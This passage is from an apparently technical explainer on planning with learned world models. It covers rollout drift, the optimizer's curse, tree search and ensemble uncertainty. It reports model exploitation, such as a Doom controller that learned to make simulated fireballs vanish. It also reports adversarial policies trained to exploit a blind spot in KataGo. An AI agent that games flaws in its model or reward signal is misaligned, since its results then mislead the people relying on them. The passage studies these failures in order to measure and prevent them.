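Suppose the corridor logs contain only positions within 10 cm of the centre line. After 25 steps without steering, about 5 percent of real trips would be outside that range, compared with 69 percent of the rollouts. In those rollouts the model has to predict from positions it has no data on, so its error per step is no longer 0.5 cm and could be almost anything. A larger error pushes the next state further from the logged positions, where the logs are even less useful for prediction.

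The same thing can happen when the state is a text description. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a made-up fact into a language-based model's state and found that step-by-step rollouts kept carrying the false fact forward, while its effect faded in a version that did not feed predicted states back in.

The model's predicted variance does not reliably rise when a rollout leaves the data, so the spread of the rollouts is not a dependable warning. The variance is as arbitrary there as it was on the waxed floor, because no term in the training penalty controls it. Chua and colleagues saw it sometimes collapse to zero and sometimes explode. Collapse is the dangerous case, because rollouts that have drifted into unfamiliar territory then stay close together. They kept the variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data,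 which helped significantly. This rules out the extremes, but the robot beyond 10 cm still gets a variance that was right for somewhere else.

Predictions can even become more confident as they get worse. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gave language models numerical solutions of physical equations and had them continue the series from their own outputs. In all the models, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell as the horizon lengthened, while the errors grew. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and were not built as world models. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that rollouts can instead spread much too widely when each step uses a different model from an ensemble.

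### An obstacle that fades

A rollout can also lose information that the model had at the start. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) looked for this in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a world model trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving. During a rollout, no new camera images update the latent state, so the model has to carry forward the information from earlier images.

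To test whether the model kept information about obstacles as it imagined ahead, they trained a probe, a small network that reads the latent state and scores how likely an obstacle is to be present. They ran it on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random obstacle case higher than a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell from 0.85 with the camera image to 0.79 after one imagined step, 0.74 after ten and 0.71 after fifteen. Over the fifteen steps, the gap between the two groups' average scores shrank by 57 percent.

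The planner measured uncertainty by the disagreement between five output heads, but this measure did not separate obstacle cases from clear ones. Its AUC was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the heads make similar predictions about how the obstacle fades. The car avoided all 28 obstacles it met when the simulator gave the planner their coordinates, but none of the nine it met without them.

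The study covers one model, trained once, with obstacles that don't move. The probe was trained on states that included a camera image, so it may read imagined states badly simply because they look different. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop rather than a steady decline. That is a fair answer for the fall from 0.79 to 0.71, but a mismatch could explain the drop at the first step, which is more than two fifths of the total. The model probably does lose information about obstacles, but the headline numbers may overstate how much.

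The failure to avoid obstacles is weaker evidence. Removing the coordinates disabled six mechanisms at once, including the planner's explicit penalty for obstacles. The researchers also penalised latent states that resembled scenes with obstacles, and the car still avoided none. But an AUC of 0.71 means some of the information remained, and a different planner might have used it.

### Futures that ignore the action

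Rollouts can look realistic and still be wrong, which researchers call hallucination, a term borrowed from work on language models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied it with a 350-million-parameter video world model that largely follows Dreamer 4. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and kept another 10 tasks back. Their dataset has 427 hours of video in all. They describe three types of failure:

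- In perceptual hallucination, the model misreads the scene before any rollout starts. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Its rollouts then begin from a familiar latent state that is wrong.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens partway through, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

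A world model that ignores the action is especially bad for planning. Its rollouts for braking and for accelerating match, as they did for the calibrated but useless model in the previous section, so a planner would wrongly conclude that the choice makes no difference.

Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among different examples and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10 percent, they count the actions as ignored. On ten tasks from the training set, shuffling raised the error by 59 percent. On the ten new tasks it raised the error by only 12 percent, and the rollouts were much worse than repeating the last real frame. After further training that included 50 recordings of human play per task, shuffling raised the error on the new tasks by 142 percent. They conclude that hallucination comes mainly from sparse data, though they tested only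 simulated tasks and one model size.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss errors in how a world model responds to actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared released versions of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in latent states. Agents earned less reward when their models responded less accurately to actions, but the error in predicted reward stayed small and nearly constant.

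One of Hansen and Wang's results favours the single model. They repeated each of the model's predictions with the same past and action but different random noise, and measured how much the results varied, adjusting for how much the scene was moving. This spread had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how badly the rollouts went, and it picked out the tasks with diverging scenes with an AUC of 0.93. However, the amount of motion in the scene did equally well without any measure of uncertainty. The spread was more useful for ignored actions, at 0.87 against 0.80 for motion.

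These tests used new recordings of the 200 training tasks, so they don't show that the spread would work as well on unfamiliar tasks. The spread can also rank errors well and still be the wrong size. In Singh's study, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error at 100 steps, even though it was too small by a factor of 31. Such a signal could help a developer decide where to collect more data, but a planner couldn't calculate the risk of a collision from it.

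## Why planners pick out the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the best simulated result. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. So even if the model's errors average zero over all plans, it will usually overestimate the value of the plan that the planner picks.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest estimate A and the truly best plan B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so the model overstates A by at least as much as it overstates B. Which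 plan is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error on B averages zero. The error on A therefore averages zero or more.

Suppose the delivery robot compares K routes that would all really take 60 seconds, and the model's errors on the routes are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ. The robot picks the route with the shortest predicted time. On average, that prediction is too short by 1.54τ if K is 10, 2.51τ if K is 100 and 3.24τ if K is 1,000. The error keeps growing slowly as K increases, reaching about 4.9τ for a million routes.

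Sampling error adds to this. If the time of a single trip has standard deviation σ and each route gets n rollouts, the estimates have an error variance of τ² + σ²/n. The table uses τ = 4 seconds and σ = 20 seconds, and shows how many seconds, on average, the winning route's simulated time falls below its actual time.

| Routes compared | 25 rollouts each | 2,500 rollouts each | Unlimited rollouts |
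|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

More rollouts per route remove the part of the planner's error that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from the model's mistakes. With 100 routes and 2,500 rollouts each, the planner expects its chosen route to take about 50 seconds, with a standard error of 0.4 seconds, and the trip takes 60. Using more computing power to consider more routes instead widens the gap. Rescoring the chosen route with fresh rollouts helps guard against lucky draws, but those rollouts come from the same model, so they would also average about 50 seconds.

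These figures are close to a worst case, for two reasons. One is that the routes are equally good. When Smith and Winkler separated the true values of three options by one standard deviation of the estimates, the average overstatement fell from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the highest estimate belonged to the best option 73 percent of the time. With a separation of two standard deviations, the overstatement was 0.21. (These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse look much easier to escape.)

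Picking the plan with the highest predicted value overstates that value more when the model's errors on different plans are more independent. Many of the plans a planner compares differ in only an action or two, so the model tends to be wrong about them in the same way. If the errors on any two plans have a correlation of r, the overstatement due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The error that all the plans share doesn't affect which one the planner picks, but it still makes the prediction wrong.

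### Plans the model knows least about

If all the routes are equally good, the robot does no worse by picking the most overrated one, though it arrives later than predicted. The curse does more harm when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others.

Suppose the robot knows one route well, and the model correctly predicts that it takes 60 seconds. Another 100 routes are unfamiliar. Each would actually take 65 seconds, but the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The fastest of these in simulation will appear to take about 55 seconds. The chance that at least one appears to take less than 60 seconds is over 99.99 percent, so the robot will almost always choose a slower route because of the model's errors on unfamiliar routes.

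Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior estimate. If unfamiliar routes typically take 65 seconds, give or take 2, and the model's error is 4 seconds, the simulated time gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2. The estimate for the promising route then rises from 55 seconds to 63, so the robot keeps to the route it knows. But the calculation requires the size of the model's error, which rollouts from a single model don't provide.

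Machine-learning researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes it as concentrated where data are thin, and gives the example of an agent that reaches its goal in a simulated maze by passing through a wall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the world. The paper proves that, when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, any model that ranks them differently from the world must get at least one pair backwards, unless all policies are equally good in the model or all are equally good in the world. The idea behind the proof is that if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in the world, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no such change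 exists, the two rankings are the same.

The theorem also holds when the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies, but it doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would find it. The paper's second result limits the size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that an agent can earn at most 1 in a single step, and the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability at each step. If the effective horizon is 11 steps or less, no policy can beat another by more than 1 in the model and lose to it by more than 1 in the world.

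High average accuracy does not stop a planner from picking out a model's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to the robot. Suppose the value of a trip rises in proportion to speed until the robot reaches 99 percent of full speed, then drops steeply to zero at full speed, where the robot tips over. Developers fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data from all speeds. The line's typical error is only about 6 percent of the highest possible value. But the line is highest at full speed, so the planner picks full speed, where the predicted value is 99.5 percent of the highest possible value and the true value is zero. A second model of the same kind, trained on separate data, would also rate full speed highest.

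Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with job prospects set so that no assignment could raise total employment. Planning and evaluating with a fitted model still produced apparent gains of around 60 percent. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions optimised on data. Of these, 53 evaluated the decisions with an estimated model, including 35 that used the same model to choose them. These are one-step decisions with no rollouts in which errors could build up, so selection alone can produce a large false gain.

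### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation is the Doom controller mentioned earlier, from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). In the task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then evolved a small controller inside it. Each generation had 64 candidates, and each candidate's score was its average over 16 rollouts.

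In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Nothing like this works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the world model's internal memory.

They then varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step, and trained a controller at each setting. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. A random policy scores 210 in the real game, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

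| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated scores had the smallest spread and the largest error. The model represents the next step as a mixture of several possibilities, and at this temperature it almost never draws the one in which a monster fires. Any policy survives in such a game, so the controller had nothing to learn, and the large error doesn't really come from clever exploitation of the model.

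Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It probably also made exploits harder to use, because a trick that requires steering the model through a precise series of internal states fails when random noise keeps disturbing the rollout. The controller then has to find behaviour that works across many slightly different futures, which is more likely to carry over to the real game.

The temperature does not measure epistemic uncertainty. It is the same everywhere, so the model gets no extra randomness in states where it has little data. The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to choose it. That choice requires scores from the real game, where 1.15 was the best of the five temperatures. At that setting, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulation. Later methods try to be more selective. For example, *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi,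 Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses a model ensemble to give uncertain simulated steps less weight in training.

### One model or several in a flow controller

A model ensemble is harder to exploit if its members err in different places, because a bad plan then gets a high average score only if most members overestimate it. Weiner and Geise (2024), in *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations*, compared one network with ensembles of five and ten. Their controllers rotate cylinders in a moving fluid to reduce the forces on the cylinders. A computationally demanding fluid simulation served as the real world, and the networks approximated it with less computation.

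In the harder task, which has three cylinders, all versions reached similar final rewards, even the single network, though the ensemble of ten reached the highest. Weiner and Geise discarded rollouts whose predicted forces were wildly unrealistic, ten with the single network and none with either ensemble, but they trained each version only once. In the one-cylinder task, which they repeated five times, the ensembles also produced fewer bad rollouts, and most versions again ended with similar rewards.

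But the single network benefited from training that returned to the full simulation every fourth episode, which left the agent little time to learn to exploit the network's errors, and from the filter, which removed the most extreme errors. The single network also learned from all the data, while each network in an ensemble learned from only part of it.

The ensembles also indicated when to return to the full simulation. Training continued on the networks only while each policy update improved results in enough of them. With five networks and a lenient threshold, the one-cylinder task needed the full simulation in 15 percent of episodes, with no loss of performance. With ten networks and a threshold of three, the share dropped to 6 percent, but training became unstable and the controller fell short of the best result.

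### How large the gap is in recent robot models

Several papers from 2026 compare success rates in a learned model with success rates outside it. *WoVR+* (2026) reports the closest match, a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real success rates for two robot policies on three tasks, with 120 simulated and 120 real trials per policy-task pair. *ViTacWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 over 600 paired trials, with an average gap of 12 percentage points. So a model can rank policies quite well but still be too inaccurate to estimate their success rates.

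*DreamTrue* (2026) checked the direction of the errors against a conventional simulator. A baseline world model was off by 12.9 points on average, mostly because it showed the robot completing grasps that had failed. The line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9 percent for a policy that never succeeds. An improved model cut the average error to 7.1 points and had almost no overall bias.

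*WoVR+* and *DreamTrue* tested policies that came from outside the world model. Their results are a fair test of the model's accuracy, but they don't show what happens after an optimiser has searched the model for high scores. *WoVR* (2026) tested policies trained in imagination. A basic version of this training raised real success rates by 13.4 percentage points on one robot but only 3.4 on another, noisier one. The paper attributes the smaller gain to hallucination in the world model. This is plausible, but with 90 trials per robot, 3.4 points is about three extra successes, too few to say much about the cause.

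*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a trained agent swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

### What replanning can correct

Replanning works well against many of the errors described so far. If the robot in the corridor replans at every step, its model's drift never builds up in its actual movements. The robot may also stop preferring an overrated route once it has driven a few metres along it and seen that it is slow.

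Replanning helps only if the new observation changes the prediction that was wrong. Suppose every door in the robot's logs opened as the robot approached, and its planned shortcut ends at a locked door. The robot stops in front of it and replans. The camera shows a closed door, as it did just before every other door opened, so in the new rollouts the door opens at the next step. The shortcut still looks best, and the robot waits. It will get the same result each time it replans unless its developers retrain its model or give it some memory of failed attempts. The planner also chooses again each time, so it can drop one overrated route and pick another.

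Replanning also doesn't help after an action the agent cannot undo. On the wet road, the robot finds out how little grip it has when it brakes, and by then it may be unable to stop within 11 m. The same goes for an agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

Both problems can occur together. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. The car was presumably still receiving new sensor readings, but they didn't help the planner because its model left the person out.

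## Tree search and the meaning of visit counts

A planner that scores whole plans usually gives every candidate the same number of rollouts. Tree search instead devotes most of its simulations to the actions that look best so far. The standard method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), returns a recommended action and a visit count for each option, which is the number of simulations that passed through it. If the model is learned, these visits test an action only inside the model, even when a count of 9,900 out of 10,000 makes the action look thoroughly tested.

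### One simulation, step by step

The root of the tree is the current state. Each branch stands for an action and leads to the state that the model predicts. Every branch stores its visit count n and the average value q of the simulations that went through it. One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search takes the branch with the highest score at each state until it reaches an action it has not tried.
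2. Expansion: the model predicts the reward and the next state for that action, and the search adds the new state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the search estimates the reward still to come from the new state. Older programs play on to the end with a simple policy. Newer ones use a value network, a neural network trained to predict future reward.
4. Backup: the search adds this estimate to the rewards along the path and updates the average of every branch on the way. A branch with four visits and an average of 0.70 that gets a result of 0.90 now has five visits and an average of 0.74.

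When the simulations run out, the agent usually takes the action with the most visits at the root.

The best-known score for the selection step is called UCT:

score(a) = q(a) + C √(2 ln N / n(a))

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, n(a) is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant. The second term, the exploration bonus, is large for branches with few visits, so the search keeps returning to them.

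The bonus comes from sampling statistics. If values lie between 0 and 1, C is 1, and the n results are independent draws, the probability that the average understates the mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/N⁴. But this is the mean in the model, so the bonus accounts for sampling error but not model error.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing between the corridor and the shortcut with the locked door, which it has never tried, and that a route's value is the chance of arriving on time. The model gives the shortcut a value of 0.9, though it is really worth 0, and correctly gives the corridor 0.55. If the simulated averages stay at 0.9 and 0.55, UCT with C = 1 divides its simulations like this:

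| Simulations | Through the shortcut | Shortcut's average value | Shortcut's exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | about 940 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | about 9,900 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The bonus falls to an eighth of its size while the robot stands still. The value stays at 0.9 because nothing in the search could lower it. A shortcut that really was worth 0.9 would get the same visit counts.

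*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) points out that with more simulations, the values in the tree converge to those of the best policy in the learned model. It adds that where the model is inaccurate, the chosen action can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment. The optimizer's curse also applies at every state in the tree, because the selection step favours branches the model overrates.

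### AlphaZero and MuZero

How much of the tree can be wrong depends on which parts are learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, searches with the true rules, so the positions in its tree are always correct. It learns a value network and a policy network, which gives each move a prior probability before the search starts.

MuZero learns the rules as well. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things that AlphaZero takes from the rules: the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero uses its networks for all three, except that it still checks which moves are legal at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can simulate an illegal move or play on after the game is over, and it relies on the networks having learned to make this harmless. When AlphaZero's search reaches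 the end of a game, it gets the actual result, which can correct a bad estimate, whereas MuZero's search gets another prediction.

MuZero's learned model is also deterministic. When a simulation returns to a branch, the search looks up the stored state instead of drawing a new one, then examines one new state further down the tree. So the branch's visit count is not a sample size, even within the model.

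Both programs replace UCT with a rule called PUCT, which uses the prior P(a) from the policy network:

score(a) = q(a) + P(a) · C · √N / (1 + n(a))

In Go, with up to 361 possible moves, the prior saves a great deal of computation, but it can also cause the search to miss a good move. MuZero normally runs 800 simulations per move in board games. With its published constants, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 percent scores about 0.04 after those 800 simulations, and the search will not try it while any other move scores higher. The score would not reach 0.5 until about 43,000 simulations. A mistake in the policy network can therefore keep the search from trying the move that would expose a mistake in the value network.

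### How visit counts train the policy

MuZero and AlphaZero also train their policy networks to match each move's share of the visits in their own searches. If the robot were trained this way, 80 visits out of 100 would give the shortcut a target of 0.8. The next search would start with a higher prior for the shortcut, so PUCT would send more simulations there, and the next target could be higher still.

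Real experience can break this loop. The agent plays the moves it prefers, and the value network trains on what happened. The network learns from the final result in board games, and in Atari games from the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's own estimate of later rewards. A robot that kept meeting the locked door would soon learn a lower value for the shortcut.

But the loop continues if the agent learns from fixed recordings, or if a situation never comes up in training. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, searches positions from old games again with the latest network, and takes the policy targets for 80 percent of its updates from these new searches. With data limited to 200 million frames per Atari game, its median score was 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier method. Still, the new visit counts add no observations of the game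 beyond those in the old recordings.

Visit counts also affect which experience the agent collects. Late in Atari training, MuZero raises the counts to the fourth power before using them as probabilities for its next action. If two actions split the visits 80 to 20, the agent then takes the first 99.6 percent of the time and rarely sees what the second would do.

### When more search helps

Searching longer can work well if the model is good. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, and it matched the performance of a search that used the true rules. In Atari, the gains were smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest model inaccuracy as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that the policy network already played well with a single simulation, which left little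 to gain.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) supports the first explanation. It found that the learned model can become less accurate for policies that differ from the one that collected the data, which limits how much planning can improve on that policy. Removing the policy network's guidance harmed planning with the learned model more than planning with the true one, except in the Atari game Breakout. In Breakout, extra simulations helped, but the search never beat the policy network used alone. The prior seems to keep the search close to familiar behaviour, protecting it but also causing it to find fewer improvements.

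More search can also make results worse. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested AlphaZero-style search on a small language model solving school mathematics problems. Each action adds a sentence to the solution, so the search always predicts the next state correctly, and only the value and policy estimates can be wrong. Accuracy was 56.0 percent with a small search budget, 56.7 percent with a medium one and 53.6 percent with a large one. In the search trees that produced wrong answers, a few actions received most of the visits. This imbalance grew with the budget, and the program favoured the most-visited action even when a rarely visited one might have been better.

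They then changed how the search divides its simulations at the root, using sequential halving. This rule gives all candidates equal numbers of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. With this rule and a change to how the search samples candidates, accuracy rose from 55.1 to 57.9 and then 58.4 percent as the budget grew. Both versions used the same value network, so its errors alone can't explain the original decline. The original search rule also committed to those errors too early. Even so, the improved search gained only 3.3 points from at least eight times as much text.

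### A blind spot in Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) provides evidence on the limits of search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches with the true rules and learned networks, as AlphaZero does. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it leads KataGo into a type of position that KataGo's network badly misjudges.

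KataGo is estimated to be much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, yet the opponent won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The opponent still won 82 percent of 50 games at one million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. About 2,400 times as much search therefore reduced the opponent's win rate by only about a quarter, though the 95 percent interval for the 72 percent figure runs from roughly 58 to 84 percent. During most of a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99 percent, often until one move before the decisive capture.

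Search probably helped because the program had the correct rules. Once the tree reaches the capture, the stones are gone from the simulated board and the network can evaluate what is left. Until then, the network that misjudges the position also guides the search. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but isn't enough to make it fully robust. A program with learned rules would have another problem, because its model might not predict the capture at all.

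KataGo's developer later added positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences, and trained new opponents against the defended programs. With 65,536 visits per move, one defended program lost 56 percent of its games to a new opponent and another lost 42 percent. Search worked better against some weaknesses than others. One opponent won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with a different trick, but its win rate fell faster than the others' as KataGo searched more.

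These are worst cases because the opponents were trained to find the weakness. KataGo's estimates are far better in ordinary games, and its results against human players show that confidence in a superhuman program is usually justified. But a planner can find overrated positions without an opponent, and in these games KataGo chose moves that led to positions it rated as nearly won.

### Counting real experience in the search

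Oren and colleagues' Epistemic MCTS adds an uncertainty estimate that depends on real experience. When the search expands a state, it stores the variances of the predicted reward and the estimated value, both meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. In one version, the reward variance is about 1/c, where c is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state in the real environment. Another version estimates novelty from a network's prediction error. For the value variance, a separate network learns to predict how much uncertainty lies further ahead.

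The search then backs these variances up the tree along with the values. If γ is the discount factor, the variance at one step of a path is

variance of this reward + γ² × variance from the next step

The search computes a branch's σ by averaging the standard deviations of all the simulations through it. Unlike a standard error, this average does not shrink with √n, because every simulation uses the same model and they may all be wrong together. Oren and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound however strongly the simulations' errors are correlated. If the shortcut's simulations each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the branch's σ is 0.5 after both 100 and 10,000 simulations.

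The selection rule gets one new term:

score(a) = q(a) + β σ(a) + C √(2 ln N / n(a))

A positive β makes the agent favour options it is uncertain about. If β = 1 and σ is 0.5 for the shortcut and 0.05 for the corridor, their scores without the last term are 1.40 and 0.60. The robot therefore goes to the door, finds it locked and gets new data to learn from.

With β = −1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.50, so the robot takes the corridor. A β between 0 and about −0.78 would add too little caution, and the robot would still go to the locked door. Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β for learning from fixed recordings, where an agent cannot check its guesses, but their experiments use the estimate only for exploration.

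The formula for a single path assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it understates errors that persist, as the noise term did for ten stops on the same road. Oren and colleagues say that independence may be reasonable for a table of separate estimates but not for neural networks in general. Their alternative is to add the standard deviations, which is safe for any correlation. Underestimating uncertainty may only slow an explorer's search, but it is more serious for a cautious agent because it makes a risky path look safe.

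### What the experiments tested

One test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. On a 40 by 40 grid, random choices would reach that corner about once in a trillion attempts. The table shows the average number of real steps before the agent first found the reward in successful runs, with the share of successful runs in brackets. The middle column shows results for an agent that has uncertainty estimates but does not back them up through the tree.

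| Model used for the search | Epistemic MCTS | Uncertainty without the tree | Ordinary MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True transitions (AlphaZero) | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | no successes in 20 runs |
| Learned latent model (MuZero) | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | no successes in 20 runs |
| Learned model of the actual grid | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | no successes in 20 runs |

Backing up the uncertainty roughly halved the time to the reward with the first two models and cut it by a third with the last. However, the MuZero version relied on a copy of the true environment, which a real agent wouldn't have. MuZero's latent states don't identify squares of the grid, so the experiment used the copy to track each simulated path and look up how often the agent had visited those squares. The version in the last row didn't need the copy, so it is better evidence that the method can work with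 a learned model, though only in a very simple world.

In the other main experiment, the agent wrote programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. It filled in memory addresses, each with 16 possible values, and got a reward only when the program passed every test. The easier task has a known solution of two addresses, or about 256 possibilities to search. The harder one, copying the input to the output, has a known solution of six, or about 16.8 million possibilities. Over 15 runs, Epistemic MCTS needed far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero on the harder task.

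How the agent defined "new" made a clear difference. The version that counted only distinct inputs and outputs, and so looked for instructions that changed something, found a correct program much earlier than the version that counted every distinct program state. The same choice would matter for the robot. An estimator that keeps a count for each door would assign high uncertainty to the unused door. An estimator that uses the camera image might assign it the same low uncertainty as the other doors, and then even a strongly negative β wouldn't stop the robot.

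Other recent searches use uncertainty in similar ways. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) uses the variance of a statistical model to guide the selection and expansion steps. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed budget between exploring new steps of a language model's reasoning and rescoring existing ones. Each rescoring uses a randomly altered version of the scoring network, so repeated scores can reveal some epistemic uncertainty that repeated visits with a fixed network cannot.

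### Worst cases and several models

A search can also assume that the model is wrong in the most harmful way. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) consider all transition probabilities within some distance of the simulator's and back up the worst value that any of them produces. In a betting game, ordinary search that assumed even or favourable odds settled on a single large bet, which failed badly when the real odds were lower. The worst-case search made several smaller bets and performed more consistently.

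The results in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, are harder to interpret. Both kinds of search planned for a slip probability of 0.3. When the real probability was 0.5, ordinary search succeeded 7 percent of the time and the worst-case versions between 8 and 20 percent. But when the model was exactly right, ordinary search still succeeded only 10 percent of the time, and the best worst-case version 35 percent. With a correct model, ordinary search should find the best policy given enough simulations. Much of the worst-case versions' advantage therefore probably comes from how the methods behave with few simulations rather than from protection against model error.

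Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, search with a model ensemble instead. The agent learns from fixed recordings and keeps a probability for each model. As the search follows a path, it raises the probabilities of the models that best predicted the steps so far. It also subtracts from each reward a penalty proportional to the models' disagreement about the step's value. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the value estimates at the ends of the paths, the search converges to the best value in this pessimistic model, which may differ from the best value in the real environment.

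The method averaged 80.3 points on twelve simulated control tasks, compared with 76.5 for the best earlier method that also used a learned model. Removing the penalty lowered the average. A MuZero-style agent did far worse on the same recordings, though Chen and colleagues attribute that partly to its learning the model and the policy in a single stage. They also used their method to steer the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor, where it tracked its targets better than a version without tree search. The simulator was a neural network trained on data from a real reactor, so the result doesn't show how the controller would handle anything the network models incorrectly.

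## Measuring what the model does not know

A planner that avoids uncertain actions, or tries them in order to learn, needs an estimate of its world model's epistemic uncertainty. Rollouts from one ordinary network don't provide it. Researchers estimate it by training several networks and comparing their predictions, or by training one network so that gaps in its knowledge show up in its predictions.

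### The probabilistic ensemble

The most common method compares networks that trained on slightly different data. From N recorded transitions, developers draw N at random with replacement, so some records appear several times and about 37 percent not at all. They train a network on this sample, then repeat the procedure until they have B networks, each starting from different random weights. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap. (A deep ensemble skips it. Its networks all train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the records.)

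Each network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance vᵢ for the next state. The two estimates are then

aleatoric = average of the vᵢ

epistemic = variance of the μᵢ

These are the two terms of the law of total variance, with the B networks representing all the plausible models. For the five stopping models, the terms were 1 and 3.3 m².

Chua and colleagues illustrated the method on 2,000 points from a noisy sine wave with a wide gap in the middle. The networks' predictions agreed near the points and tended to differ elsewhere. With no data to constrain them there, the predictions depend on each network's initial weights and training sample. They can still agree on a wrong answer, because nothing forces them to differ.

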